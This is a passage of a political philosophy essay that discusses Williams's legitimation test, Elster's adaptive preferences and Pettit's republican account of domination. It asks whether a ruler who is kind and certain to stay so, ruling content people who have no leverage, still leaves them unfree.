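The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a state has to justify its power to each person it rules. Otherwise its rule is only successful force, like the Spartans' rule over the helots, a subject population they treated as enemies. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he added that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

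Suppose a government abolishes elections and then teaches children that voting leads to civil war. Thirty years later, almost everyone is glad there are no elections. The government cannot use their agreement to show that it was right, because its teaching would have produced the same agreement whether or not voting leads to civil war.

It is hard to tell which beliefs power has produced. Every state influences what children learn, and schools in democracies teach them to value democracy. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggests asking whether people would still hold a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. Someone taught at a state school that vaccines are safe could look at the medical evidence and keep the belief, while someone taught there that voting causes civil war might give up that belief after reading about other countries.

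This test would matter more as people lost leverage, because a ruler would have more control over what they heard and less to fear from being caught lying. It would matter to a ruler who wants to be able to say truthfully that people accept his rule, but not to one who wants only quiet obedience. This reason does not depend on outcomes either, since people might be happy and well fed under a government whose justification failed the test.

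In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that changes, without anyone intending it, only because the options have narrowed. It differs from learning, as when a person tries something and finds that she dislikes it, and from a deliberate decision to want less. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option returns. If the fox finds a ladder and the grapes seem sweet again, then he had decided they were sour without learning anything about them.

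Adaptive preferences create a problem for anyone who judges outcomes by whether people get what they want. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 with a vote and 5 without one. She loses the vote, gets used to living without it, and then rates life without a vote at 8 and life with one at 6. By her earlier preferences she has lost 3 points, and by her present ones she would lose 2 by getting the vote back. If we counted only her present preferences, we would favour whichever arrangement she had most recently adapted to.

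Elster's argument is therefore useful even to someone who doesn't value agency for its own sake. Such a person can count only the wants that people would keep if they had a real choice, and a government could identify those wants by temporarily restoring the choice. But if happiness is all that counts, and people would be equally happy with or without the choice, it makes no difference how they came to be happy.

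### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who revived the republican idea of freedom, thinks people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Hume's weak creatures are in the same position, since they keep their possessions only as long as the strong permit it.

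Some of Pettit's reasons concern outcomes. People who depend on a master's mood live with uncertainty, and they may flatter him or avoid annoying him. But Pettit also thinks domination gives them an inferior status, which is bad even if the master never interferes and they never worry about it.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that citizens avoid domination by the state only if they share control over it equally. They will still lose some votes, but they should be able to regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than a sign that someone else is their master. A ruler who can ignore what citizens say still dominates them, even if he hears them out and they accept his rule, as a slave may accept a master.

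Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. On their view, people under a ruler who will almost certainly leave them alone are almost as free as people with no ruler. Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always join together and dominate everyone else, so democracy cannot make people free if the mere possibility of interference makes them unfree. Pettit's argument is more convincing if domination comes in degrees, because it is much harder for millions of people to combine against a minority than for one ruler to give an order to machines.

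The disagreement is sharpest over a ruler who is certain to stay kind, knows what everyone needs, and rules people who are content. His subjects lose no welfare by being ruled, he needs no objections to find his mistakes, and nobody has to fear his successor. Pettit would still call these people unfree, while someone who gives agency no value of its own would see nothing wrong with the arrangement.

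No actual ruler could offer people that certainty. They would have to trust him, and if he broke that trust after they had lost all their leverage, they could do nothing about it. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has good reason to agree with Pettit that people should keep some control, while disagreeing with him about why it matters.
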